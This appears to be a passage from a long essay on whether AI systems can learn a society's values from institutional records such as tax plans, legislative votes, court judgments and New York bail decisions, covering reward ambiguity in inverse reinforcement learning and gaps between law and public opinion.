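But parties can make similar proposals without sharing an ideal. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that they compete for the many middle-income voters, and that they avoid radical plans because they will later have to form a coalition. The programmes have real consequences, since 92 per cent of the measures in the coalition agreement for 2012 to 2017 had appeared in one of them. Groups that benefit from the existing system may also block changes. The economists therefore use the term "political weights", which reflect both a party's concern for each group and its strategy for winning votes and joining a government.

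The method can also make the parties look more alike than they are. A party that starts from the current tax code and changes a few rates will get weights close to the existing ones, even if it would have designed a very different system from scratch. The study therefore shows that the parties offered similar taxes, but is much weaker evidence that they wanted the same society. It has no weights for Pim Fortuyn's populist party, which came second in the election but sent no tax plan to CPB.

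Even a single party's weights can be hard to interpret as values. The Socialists proposed to withdraw a child subsidy completely at an income of €90,000, so their implied weight on people just below that income is much higher than on those just above it. Probably no one in the party cared that much more about a family with €89,000 than one with €91,000.

### Groups that keep themselves consistent

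List and Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that groups can be agents in their own right, even though their theorem seems to count against group objectives. On their account, a group is an agent if it forms judgments and goals, acts on them and corrects inconsistencies between them. To stay consistent, the group must sometimes accept a conclusion that most of its members reject. Justice Kennedy did something similar when he deferred to his colleagues about the confession. If the judges in the barge case voted on each condition and then drew the conclusion from those votes, the owner would have to pay, and the court's reasons would match its verdict.

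This is a good answer to the claim that only individuals can have objectives, but the objective still depends on the voting procedure. The same three judges would excuse the owner if they voted directly on the verdict. A researcher can learn a consistent rule from a court that votes on each condition, but she would learn a different rule if the same judges used another procedure.

Procedures can also limit cycles. Shepsle and another political scientist, Barry Weingast, argued in 1981 that congressional committees and restrictions on amendments make legislation more stable than theories of cycling had predicted. If members can vote on only one issue at a time, they may settle on a middle position for each, even if some combination of changes could have beaten the result in a vote. A rule that requires unanimity to replace the current budget would stop Ana, Ben and Cleo from cycling through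 budgets, because no two of them could overturn it. But a researcher might then take a budget that has lasted for years as a sign that the members are content with it.

An institution's voting procedure may itself reflect a society's values. A constitution that requires a two-thirds majority to abolish a right is evidence that its drafters wanted that right to survive ordinary changes of opinion. Inferring a value from the voting rule avoids treating each result as the preference of a single mind.

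The premise is also more plausible for an agency with one person in charge. The EPA's decisions on toxic air pollutants before 1987 fit a single price per cancer case, and they were not made by majority vote among rival members.

### Recovering several value systems

A researcher can try to recover several objectives, along with the influence of the people who hold them, instead of assuming there is only one. In *The Welfare of Nations*, Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2025) assume that each group in society has its own view of how much each group's well-being should count. The government's weight on a group is then the sum of these views about that group, each multiplied by the political influence of those who hold it.

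The economists first looked for the overall weights that would make the French and American tax systems optimal, using each country's labour, capital and consumption taxes and public debt from 1995 to 2007. The American weights rise with people's earning power, while the French weights are higher at both ends than in the middle. These weights apply to well-being rather than money. An extra dollar adds less to a rich person's well-being than to a poor person's, so the American weight on a dollar still falls as income rises over most of the range.

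Taxes can be used to infer the total weight a government gives each income group, but not how that weight came about. Suppose the government gives 40 per cent of its weight to the poor and 60 per cent to the rich. The two groups may have equal power and agree on this split, or each may care only about itself and the rich may have 60 per cent of the power. Le Grand and colleagues assumed each group's political power rather than inferring it from taxes, setting it in proportion to turnout at different incomes in the 2007 French and 2008 American presidential elections. From the many sets of group views that would then add up to the right total, they chose the one closest to pure self-interest. On these assumptions, most American groups favour people with higher earning power.

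It also shows what can happen when a government adopts another country's objective. The economists looked for the American tax system whose implied weights would come closest to the French ones. Under that system, public debt rose from 63 to 299 per cent of national output, the tax on capital fell from 36 to 9 per cent, and labour taxes became far more progressive than France's. An AI system trained on French values and asked to reform American taxes might recommend these changes, although no French government has made similar ones.

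Computer scientists have tried a different approach, sorting people into groups by what they choose. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, used a survey of 388 Swiss train travellers. Each traveller made nine choices between two routes that differed in journey time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that travellers cared about speed, cost and comfort, and that everyone meant the same thing by these words. Their algorithm assigns each person to a group, finds the weights on the three values that best fit each group's choices, and repeats both steps.

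With only one group, the algorithm put almost all the weight on comfort and matched 80.7 per cent of the choices. With three groups, it matched 84.5 per cent:

| Group | Travellers (average of ten runs) | Weight on speed | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Speed | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

The improvement in fit is small, but the single value system would have given cost almost no weight. The groups are also plausible, since business travellers were overrepresented in the speed group and shoppers in the cost group, although the algorithm was not given the purpose of any trip. The large weight on comfort is less certain. When one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, the researchers let the algorithm decide which was more comfortable, so it may have attributed to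 comfort some choices that people made for other reasons.

The number of groups was partly the researchers' choice. The algorithm always used as many groups as they allowed. Its score for balancing accuracy against simplicity was best with two, but they preferred three because two groups hardly improved the fit. The data are also individuals' survey answers, not institutional records. The same method could sort legislators by their recorded votes or judges by their dissents, but those votes would still reflect bargains and agendas.

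### Choosing one action for everyone

A developer who has recovered several value systems still has to decide how an AI system should use them. A follow-up paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), proposes an algorithm that learns a separate way of acting for each group. This suits a travel app, which can show business travellers the fastest train and shoppers the cheapest. But a railway that sets one timetable for everybody, or a government that sets taxes, has to choose between the groups' priorities.

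Averaging the three sets of weights by group size gives about 0.69 to comfort, 0.18 to speed and 0.13 to cost. If each group counts equally, the weights become 0.41, 0.26 and 0.33, and cost matters more than speed. With equal counting, a developer could also increase the influence of comfort by splitting its supporters into two groups. Under majority rule, the comfort group would win every dispute because it contains two-thirds of the travellers.

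The system could instead act only where all the value systems agree. This might work for prohibitions, but it would leave the present timetable or tax schedule in place wherever people disagree, which favours those who already like it. The developer could also have the value systems vote on each pair of options, as a legislature does. If the majority's preferences form a circle, the developer could then choose the result by choosing the order of the votes, as Ana could.

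## Whether the record singles out one set of values

Even an institution with one stable objective can leave a record that fits several. Imagine a legislature that bans a recreational drug worth $200 million a year to its users. It must think that the ban is worth more than that, but it could think so for different reasons. Three imaginary legislatures would all pass the ban:

| Legislature | Deaths it expects from the drug each year | Value of preventing a death | Value of stopping drug use in itself | Total value of the ban |
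|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful | 100 | $3 million | none | $300 million |
| Protective | 20 | $15 million | none | $300 million |
| Disapproving | 0 | $3 million | $300 million | $300 million |

Suppose the drug actually kills ten people a year. A researcher who assumed that the legislators knew this and weighed only deaths against enjoyment would conclude that they valued a life at $20 million or more. She would be wrong about all three legislatures.

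Their next decisions would differ. If chemists invented a harmless version of the drug, the fearful and protective legislatures would allow it, but the disapproving one would ban it too. If engineers proposed a crash barrier that cost $10 million for each death it prevented, only the protective legislature would build it. An AI system that had learned from the ban alone could not predict either decision.

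### Many rewards for one behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the same problem for computers that learn by watching an agent. It characterises all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour would be optimal, and there can be a great many. One of them gives every outcome the same score, so any action is optimal. Similarly, a legislature that cared about neither deaths nor enjoyment could have banned the drug at random.

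Ng and Russell suggested choosing the candidate reward function that gives the observed behaviour the largest advantage over the alternatives. In the drug example, any value of a life above $20 million would explain the ban if legislators knew the true number of deaths. The higher the value, the better the ban looks, so a researcher who considered values up to $100 million would end up with $100 million. That number would come from her upper limit, not from anything the legislature did.

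Later researchers proposed other ways to choose among reward functions, but none removes the ambiguity from the data. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) still call the problem ill-posed, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

### Agents that make mistakes

Ng and Russell assumed that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They divided an agent into a reward function, *R*, and a planner, *p*, which turns the reward function into actions. The planner includes the agent's skills, habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to infer both parts. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function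 can fit any behaviour if the observer chooses a suitable planner.

The proof is short, and a small example gives the idea. A roads agency can afford one of three projects and builds the crash barriers:

| Project | *R* (deaths prevented) | −*R* |
|---|---|---|
| Crash barriers | 5 | −5 |
| Street lights | 2 | −2 |
| New signs | 0 | 0 |

An agency that perfectly maximises *R* builds the barriers, because 5 is the highest score in the *R* column. An agency that perfectly minimises −*R* also builds the barriers, because −5 is the lowest score in the −*R* column. This second agency wants people to die but is so incompetent that it always does the opposite of what it wants. The two agencies will choose the same project from any list, so no further observation can distinguish them. But a competent AI system that adopted −*R* as its goal would put up the signs.

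A researcher who only wants to predict the agency's next project can use either explanation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, compares this with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. The choice of explanation matters for value learning because the system keeps the reward function and discards the planner.

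When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, the murderous and incompetent agency is about as simple as the sensible one, since its program needs little more than two extra minus signs. Some useless explanations are simpler still, such as that the agency wants nothing and acts from fixed habits, or that it wants to do exactly what it does. Both add almost nothing to a bare description of its behaviour.

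A realistic explanation is probably longer because it must specify the agent's actual biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, for example, an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for goods, and it affected chocolate more than wine. They argue that the realistic explanation is longer but do not prove it. The whole result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, because somebody could design one in which the realistic explanation was the shortest.

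People nevertheless infer each other's values every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and say that nobody could have learned them from observation alone. For the roads agency, it is enough to assume that officials do not want drivers to die.

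People find it harder to agree on such assumptions when both explanations are believable. Sweden's top tax rates in the 1980s, for example, could reflect either a negative weight on the rich or a mistake. People also have less practice at recognising a legislature's mistakes than a friend's. A developer who wants to learn values from institutions must therefore decide in advance which decisions to treat as errors, and that choice partly determines which values she finds.

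### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data would lead to the same decision. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this into a test. Let *f*(*R*) be the data that an agent with reward function *R* would produce, and *g*(*R*) the decision that a system should make if *R* is correct. The data are good enough for that decision if, for every pair of reward functions,

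*f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂).

Doubling every score in a reward function changes neither the behaviour nor the best decision, so it doesn't matter whether an agency's scores are 5 and 2 or 10 and 4. But the drug ban is not enough to determine the decision on crash barriers, because the three legislatures pass the same ban but make different choices about the barrier.

Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data contain enough information to work out the best way to act in the environment the data came from. The finding assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how the agent chooses. It is fairly encouraging for a system that takes over the same job under the same conditions.

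Inconsistent choices can reveal how strongly an agent prefers one option to another. If an agency always chooses project A over project B, its choices show that it prefers A, but not by how much. If it chooses A only 73 per cent of the time, McFadden's choice formula implies that A's score is about 1 higher than B's, and if it chooses A 88 per cent of the time, about 2 higher. Skalse and colleagues warn that this information depends heavily on the exact form of the randomness. Suppose instead that one party always chooses A, its rival always chooses B, and the first party is in office 73 per cent of the time. The formula still gives a difference of 1, but this now measures the first party's electoral success rather than the strength of a preference for A.

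If a researcher's model of how values lead to decisions is wrong, collecting more data can make her more confident in a false answer. Suppose an agency values a life at $5 million but believes that its rules prevent twice as many deaths as they do. It will pay up to $10 million for a rule that actually prevents one death. A researcher who assumes that the agency knows the true number will infer a value of about $10 million. Her margin of error may include $5 million after ten decisions, but it will not after a thousand. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that such models are rarely exactly right, but leave the study of wrong ones to future work. A later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), studies wrong models together with the problem that different values can fit the same record.

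### What institutional records leave out

The theorems assume that the observer knows which options the agent had, but institutional records often omit them. For example, a council might build 40 homes for $4 million instead of 20 homes for $3 million. It paid an extra $1 million for 20 more homes, so it seems to value each one at $50,000 or more. But if it also turned down a site where 80 homes would have cost $5 million, it passed up another 40 homes at only $25,000 each. No single value per home fits both choices, so something else must have influenced the council, such as objections from the neighbours. If the minutes do not mention the larger site, the researcher will report a value of at least $50,000 and have no reason to doubt it.

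The larger site may also have been impossible to use, perhaps because a railway company owned it and refused to sell. In that case the council never rejected it, and the estimate of $50,000 still holds. The researcher needs to know which options were feasible as well as which ones the council considered. Otherwise the researcher will mistake a legal or practical constraint for a preference. For example, the 1987 court ruling on air pollution could have raised the EPA's implied value per cancer case without changing what its officials valued.

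A compromise can mislead in a similar way. If half a legislature wants a two-year sentence for burglary and the other half wants ten, they may settle on six. A system that learned from the statute would treat six years as the right punishment, even though every legislator thought it was wrong.

The cases missing from court records are mostly the easy ones. George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein explained why in their 1984 theory of which disputes go to trial. Suppose a town holds drivers liable for injuries they cause while going faster than 40 mph. If a driver was going 60, his insurer pays without a trial. If he was going 20, the victim's lawyer advises her not to sue. The cases that reach court involve speeds close to 40, where both sides can expect to win, and victims win about half of them.

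Now the judges become stricter and lower the threshold to 30. Lawyers adjust their advice, so the cases that reach court are those close to 30, and victims still win about half. A researcher who counted victories would conclude that the judges' attitude to speeding had not changed. The prediction that victims win half assumes that both sides have similar stakes and equally good information. If a bus company has more at stake than an injured passenger, for example, it may settle the cases it expects to lose and win most of those that remain.

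A researcher who recorded each driver's speed could find the threshold, but she would learn little about how much worse the judges consider 60 than 41, because drivers doing 60 rarely appear in the judgments. An AI system trained on those judgments would get thousands of close cases and few of the outrageous ones that nearly everybody agrees on.

### Bail decisions in New York

Researchers can look for mistakes directly in bail decisions, because they can see what many of the defendants did next. A judge decides whether to release or detain a defendant before trial by predicting what the defendant will do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' decisions with those of an algorithm that predicts the same behaviour. In one simulation, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people,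 or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

These numbers suggest that judges predict badly, but judges may also want something the algorithm doesn't account for, such as to keep young defendants out of jail. Kleinberg and colleagues checked the possibility that judges cared especially about violent crime or racial inequality. They found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. They could not check every value a judge might have.

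Rambachan (2022) developed a method for telling mistaken predictions from unusual values in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. He argues that Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison works only if all judges have the same values and private information, and those values don't depend on who the defendant is. His method examines each judge separately. It allows for any weighting of missed court dates against unnecessary detentions, and for the judge noticing things in the courtroom that the data do not contain.

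The method needs an exclusion restriction, as the PROGRESA study did. Here it is the assumption that some traits, such as a record of missed court dates, affect only the judge's predictions and not how she values a defendant's freedom. Other traits, such as race and age, may affect how she values it.

The researcher must also estimate how many detained defendants would have missed court, which nobody observed. New York assigns cases more or less at random to the judges on a given shift, so lenient judges' decisions can be used to set an upper limit on that number. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 100 low-risk defendants of the same race and age. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 8 miss court. The lenient judge releases 95, of whom 9 miss court. If the 5 defendants the lenient judge detained would all have missed court too, the total would be 14 in 100. The strict judge's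 defendants are similar, so at most 14 − 8 = 6 of the 20 she detained, or 30 per cent, would have missed court.

Suppose the strict judge also releases some high-risk defendants of the same race and age, and 40 per cent of them miss court. If she considers that risk acceptable, she should not detain people whose risk is 30 per cent or less. Nothing she noticed in the courtroom can explain why she detained them, because those she released missed court more often than those she detained could have. Either she misjudged the risks or her values depend on a trait that the researcher excluded.

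Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied this test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, with at least 5,000 cases each. Among 25 judges, one or two would fail by chance, so the last column uses a stricter threshold:

| Traits that may affect a judge's values | Judges who fail | Judges who fail the stricter test |
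|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 |
| Race | 12 | 6 |
| Race and age | 12 | 5 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 | 8 |

At least a fifth of the judges seem to make systematic mistakes about who will miss court. They treat very low-risk and very high-risk defendants too similarly. The largest inconsistencies all involved the safest or riskiest fifth of defendants, and most involved Black defendants. For defendants in the middle, every judge's decisions were consistent with accurate predictions.

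The result depends on what the judges were trying to prevent. If they wanted to prevent both missed court dates and new arrests, and considered them equally bad, at least 64 per cent of the judges failed the test. If they could give different weights to missed court dates, violent crimes and other crimes, at least 20 per cent failed. Rambachan and Ludwig also point out that judges may learn in court about a defendant's family, which the data do not record. If married defendants were more likely to miss court, a judge who was more reluctant to jail them could fail the test without making a mistake.

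If a judge passes the test, accurate predictions and some set of values could have produced her decisions. Poor predictions and a different set of values could have produced them too, so passing doesn't prove that she predicts well. A developer who wanted to learn her values would still have to choose between these explanations.

The same ambiguity affects racial disparities. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributes about two-thirds of the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York to discrimination. It finds evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race to predict misconduct. A system that learned only from release rates could not tell how much of the difference came from each.

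Correcting the judges' mistakes also requires values from outside the record. Rambachan compared the judges with an algorithm that made the decision only for the safest and riskiest defendants. Where judges had failed the test, the algorithm did at least as well as they had, and up to 20 per cent better, by a cautious measure of social welfare. Letting the algorithm decide all of those judges' cases could make the result up to 25 per cent worse by the same measure, depending on how bad detention is relative to a missed court date. The judges' decisions did not settle that question, so Rambachan had to try a range of answers.

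### Ways to narrow the possibilities

The fearful and protective legislatures disagree about a fact, so one remedy is to find out what legislators believed. If they relied on a committee report predicting 100 deaths a year, that would rule out the protective and disapproving legislatures. Economists knew the Dutch political parties' estimates of how people respond to taxes, but they didn't know what the American public believed. This is partly why the trilemma over American taxes was harder to resolve.

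Officials can also state their values. If the drug law begins by declaring that intoxication is immoral, the best explanation becomes that the legislature disapproves of intoxication. But a statement is also behaviour, and a researcher needs a further assumption to treat it as sincere. Surveys have the same weakness. Armstrong and Mindermann note that trivial changes, such as the order of the questions, can alter how people describe their own values. Questions about beliefs may be easier to answer than questions about values. A legislator probably knows roughly how many deaths she expects from a drug, but she may never have put a dollar value on a life.

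An experiment can change decision-makers' beliefs without changing their values. A court could give accurate risk estimates to half of its judges and let the others decide as before. If the informed judges stopped detaining low-risk defendants, their earlier decisions to detain such defendants were probably mistakes. If they kept detaining them, they might be acting on other values, or they might not trust the estimates. Few legislatures would agree to such an experiment, and researchers would learn little from one because legislatures pass so few laws.

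Studying several policies together is usually more practical. The harmless drug and the crash barrier would be enough to distinguish the three imaginary legislatures. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each source rules out something the other does not. They add that most sources from the same environment leave similar gaps, so a record of decisions made under different conditions should help more.

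Comparing policies works only if the institution applies the same values to all of them, but the EPA's decisions on pesticides, asbestos and air pollution imply very different values for preventing a case of cancer. Adding more policies doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem either, because the maximiser of *R* and the minimiser of −*R* would also make the same decisions about the drug and the barrier. The comparison can narrow the possible values only if the researcher first assumes that the institution makes only certain kinds of mistake.

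### Choices that no institution has faced

Two sets of values can fit every past decision and still give very different answers in a new situation. Suppose a government pays for job training, half of the trainees find work, and a researcher has established from its budgets that it values each training place at $5,000. The government may value a job at $10,000 and the training itself at nothing, or it may value the training at $5,000 whether or not it leads to a job. Both explanations fit the budgets, but if only one in ten trainees finds work during a recession, a place is worth $1,000 under the first and still $5,000 under the second.

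Skalse and colleagues proved a much more general result. If the chances of an action's outcomes change, then for any value one might choose, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that value under the new conditions. The proof allows rewards to depend on what happens after the action, as when the value of job training depends on whether the trainee finds a job. It also includes reward functions nobody would take seriously, such as one that values unemployment. Ruling these out makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it, because the two explanations of job training are both reasonable and still conflict.

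The votes on the 65 mph limit have the same gap, because the people who risked dying on rural interstates were mostly the people who saved time. A system that learned only the price per death might send delivery vans through villages at high speed, because the customers would save enough hours to outweigh the deaths of a few residents. No legislature had voted to trade residents' lives for customers' time. A more capable system will find more options of this kind.

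Developers could limit a system to choices that resemble those in the record, but then it would offer little guidance in new situations. Or the system could keep every set of values that fits the record and ask people to decide whenever those sets lead to different choices. For example, it could run the training scheme on its own while half of the trainees found work, and refer the decision back to the government when a recession began. This approach protects the government only if its real values are among those the system is considering.

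## Whether institutions speak for the whole society

Knowing a legislature's values exactly would not tell a researcher what the public values, because legislators' values may differ from those of the people they represent. Political scientists have compared policy with public opinion by measuring responsiveness, which means that a proposal is more likely to become law when more people support it, and congruence, which means that the law matches what the majority wants. Suppose support for a policy in ten states runs from 52 to 70 per cent, in steps of two points, and only the five states with the most support adopt it. Policy is highly responsive, but it goes against the majority in the other five states. An AI system that inferred public opinion from the ten states' laws would wrongly conclude that most people in those five states oppose the policy.

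### Average and affluent Americans

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page ran the best-known test of government responsiveness in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes (the 50th percentile) and among the affluent (the 90th percentile). They also scored the positions of major interest groups and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

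Each of the three measures predicted policy when Gilens and Page used it alone. They then put all three into one statistical model, to estimate the effect of each while holding the others constant:

| Whose preferences | Effect on policy, alone | Effect on policy, all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

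Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had "little or no independent influence". Journalists reported this as a finding that the United States was an oligarchy, although Gilens and Page had not said so.

The two income groups wanted nearly the same things, so it is hard to tell which one the government was following. Their levels of support correlated at 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. To test whether a model like theirs could separate the influence of two such similar groups, Bashir (2015) generated artificial data with the same correlations and set each group's influence himself. When he gave average citizens a true effect of 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the model estimated it as practically zero in over 20 per cent of trials. The figure of 0.03 is therefore weak evidence that average citizens had no influence.

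A simpler approach is to count who wins. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6 per cent of the 1,779 proposals. They disagreed on the other 185:

| Who favoured the proposal | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Only the affluent | 40 | 67 |
| Only the middle | 20 | 58 |

Affluent people got their way in 98 of these disputes, or 53 per cent, and middle-income people got theirs in 87. Some of the wins for the affluent moved policy to the left. For example, most affluent people wanted the government to allow the abortion pill RU-486, most middle-income people did not, and the government allowed it.

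A government that ignored both groups could also produce an almost even split, so the split does not show that they had equal influence. Most proposals fail, and in these disputes the middle opposed change more often than the affluent did. If the government had adopted 60 of the 185 proposals at random, the middle would have won about 98 disputes and the affluent about 87, the reverse of what happened. The affluent therefore did somewhat better than chance. The government adopted 37 per cent of the proposals that only they favoured and 26 per cent of those that only the middle favoured. Branham and colleagues found this difference only just statistically significant.

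The poor, at the 10th percentile, did worst. Proposals that only they favoured passed 19 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for proposals that all three groups opposed, although that gap could be due to chance.

### Two explanations for the same votes

In earlier work, Gilens had dealt with the similarity between groups by studying only proposals on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. For the 723 proposals that divided the poor and the affluent in this way, he estimated an effect of 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that choosing proposals this way produced the result through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when a researcher combines the parts. Four imaginary proposals show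 how this can happen:

| Proposal | Poor in favour | Affluent in favour | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 50% |

The chance of adoption rises with support among the poor between A and B, which the affluent like more, and between C and D, which the poor like more. Across all four proposals, though, that support seems to make no difference, because the average chance of adoption is 50 per cent whether 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the poor are in favour. The real government was more likely to adopt proposals that the affluent liked more. When Enns adjusted for this, the estimated effects became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

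This does not show that the two groups have equal influence, because two very different governments could have produced the table. One listens only to the affluent and adopts each proposal with a probability equal to their support. The other averages the two groups' support, then adds ten points if the affluent like the proposal more and subtracts ten if they like it less. The ten points give the affluent an advantage under the second government too, although it looks fairer. Enns calls his evidence on the real advantage inconclusive and accepts that Gilens's data cannot settle whether policy responds more to one income group than another.

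Researchers who used Gilens's approach in the Netherlands and Norway also found that policy followed the views of the affluent much more than those of the poor. Enns's criticism applies to their results too. He cites studies using other methods in which policy was sometimes closest to the views of middle-income or even poor people.

None of these data show how much influence billionaires have. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California.

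Value learning depends less on who caused a policy than on whether the policy matches what people want. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns argued that middle-income people can get what they want even from a government that listens only to the affluent. Suppose 72 per cent of middle-income people favour more school funding and 52 per cent favour a higher minimum wage, compared with 60 and 40 per cent of the affluent. The groups differ by 12 points on each proposal, but both support school funding more. Enns found that policy was about what it would have been if the government had followed middle-income preferences.

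Gilens objected to this view in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, arguing that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no power of their own. An AI system that learned from the resulting laws would still match the views of middle-income people on most past questions. It would fail to match them on new questions where the two groups disagree, because it would have learned the priorities of the affluent.

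### How often law matches the majority

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared state policy with majority opinion on 39 policies, on subjects such as abortion, policing and health care. National surveys include few people from small states, so Lax and Phillips used a statistical model to estimate opinion in each state. Policy was highly responsive to opinion but matched the majority's view only about half the time. Where one party dominated, policy also tended to be more extreme than voters' opinions. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up on immigration and health care, found a similar gap between policy and opinion in newer data.

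Matsusaka (2010) compared policy with majority opinion on ten prominent issues in all 50 US states and found that they matched 59 per cent of the time. On yes-or-no questions, tossing a coin would match the majority half the time.

Legislators' own votes match majority opinion a little better. Matsusaka (2024) studied 32 laws in nine states where citizens had collected enough signatures to force a referendum, which let him compare legislators' votes with their districts' votes instead of poll answers. Legislators sided with their district's majority in 66 per cent of 4,094 votes. Agreement may be higher on routine legislation, since these laws had all provoked a petition.

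All these figures probably understate how well the law as a whole matches opinion, because pollsters tend to ask about disputed policies rather than laws that almost everyone supports, such as the ban on murder.

### Criminal law and judgments of blame

Criminal law contains many rules that nearly everybody accepts, so comparing it with public opinion is more interesting at the level of details. In *Justice, Liability, and Blame*, Robinson and Darley (1995) reported 18 studies of how ordinary people assign blame. Respondents read short stories in which the researchers varied a few facts, such as how close a burglar came to completing the burglary. They then chose a punishment from a scale that started at no liability. Robinson and Darley compared the answers with the common law and with the Model Penal Code, a model statute from 1962 that many American states used when they rewrote their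 criminal laws.

The respondents shared the broad outlines of the law. They punished intended harm more than accidental harm, for example, and accepted self-defence and insanity as defences. But in virtually every study they disagreed with the Code, the common law or both on some point:

| Situation | Legal rule | Respondents' view |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted crime | Under the Code, a substantial step is enough, and the offence is usually as serious as the completed crime | The person must come close to succeeding, and deserves less punishment than for the completed crime |
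| Helping someone commit a crime | The helper is as guilty as the main offender | The helper deserves less punishment |
| Failing to save a stranger | Under the common law, usually no crime | Some liability if the rescue would have been easy |
| Unintended killing during a robbery | Murder, under the traditional felony-murder rule | Closer to manslaughter |

Some of these rules differ from people's intuitions because their drafters had another purpose. The drafters of the Model Penal Code thought that someone who tries to kill and misses is as dangerous as someone who succeeds, which gave them a reason to treat the two alike. A learner that interpreted the rule as a judgment of blame would mistake a policy on dangerous people for a belief about what they deserve.

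The public can supply a standard for checking the law only if people agree with one another. Robinson and Darley (2007) argue in *Intuitions of Justice* that intuitions about serious wrongdoing are subtle and widely shared. In a related study, Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban asked people to rank 24 short descriptions of crimes, from theft to murder, by how much punishment each deserved. The rankings were nearly identical. People agreed much less about drugs, prostitution and other conduct outside this group.

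Critics replied that the agreement depends on how a researcher describes the crime. Most people think rape deserves more punishment than theft, but they may disagree about whether a particular encounter was rape. Robinson, Jones and Kurzban (2010) answered that their critics had attributed to them several views they did not hold. Even if people agree on the ranking, a court still has to decide which description fits the facts.

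The public is sometimes more lenient than the law. Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig (2010) found that some popular crime-control measures, such as long mandatory sentences for repeat offenders, punish people more than respondents think they deserve. They argue that following shared intuitions about punishment probably wouldn't make criminal law more punitive and might make it less so. A system trained on American criminal sentences could therefore learn to favor harsher punishments than Americans think are deserved.

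### Why law and opinion come apart

One explanation is capture. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Suppose an import limit raises the price of sugar, costing ten million households $3 a year each and earning 30 producers $1 million each. Every producer has a reason to pay a lobbyist, but $3 is too little to make opposing the limit worth a household's time.

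Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States with many farm lorries tended to allow heavier loads. Limits were stricter where railways carried freight over short distances and so faced more competition from lorries. Road quality also mattered, so the limits reflected both lobbying and public concerns. A researcher who saw only the statutes might have missed the lobbying and treated the limits as a measure of how much each state worried about damage to its roads.

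Courts hear a selective sample of disputes because many people cannot afford to go to court. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems. A tenant without a lawyer may move out, and if she fails to appear in court, a judge may rule against her without writing an opinion. A large landlord can choose which cases to appeal. As a result, judgments contain far more of landlords' arguments than tenants', even if every judge is impartial.

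Laws can also outlast the opinions behind them. In 1983 about two-thirds of Irish voters approved a constitutional ban on most abortions, and in 2018 about two-thirds voted to remove it. Delay is common even when a change has broad support. In the American data, the government adopted only 40 per cent of the proposals that majorities of poor, middle-income and affluent people all supported. An AI system should not assume that people support a law just because nobody has repealed it.

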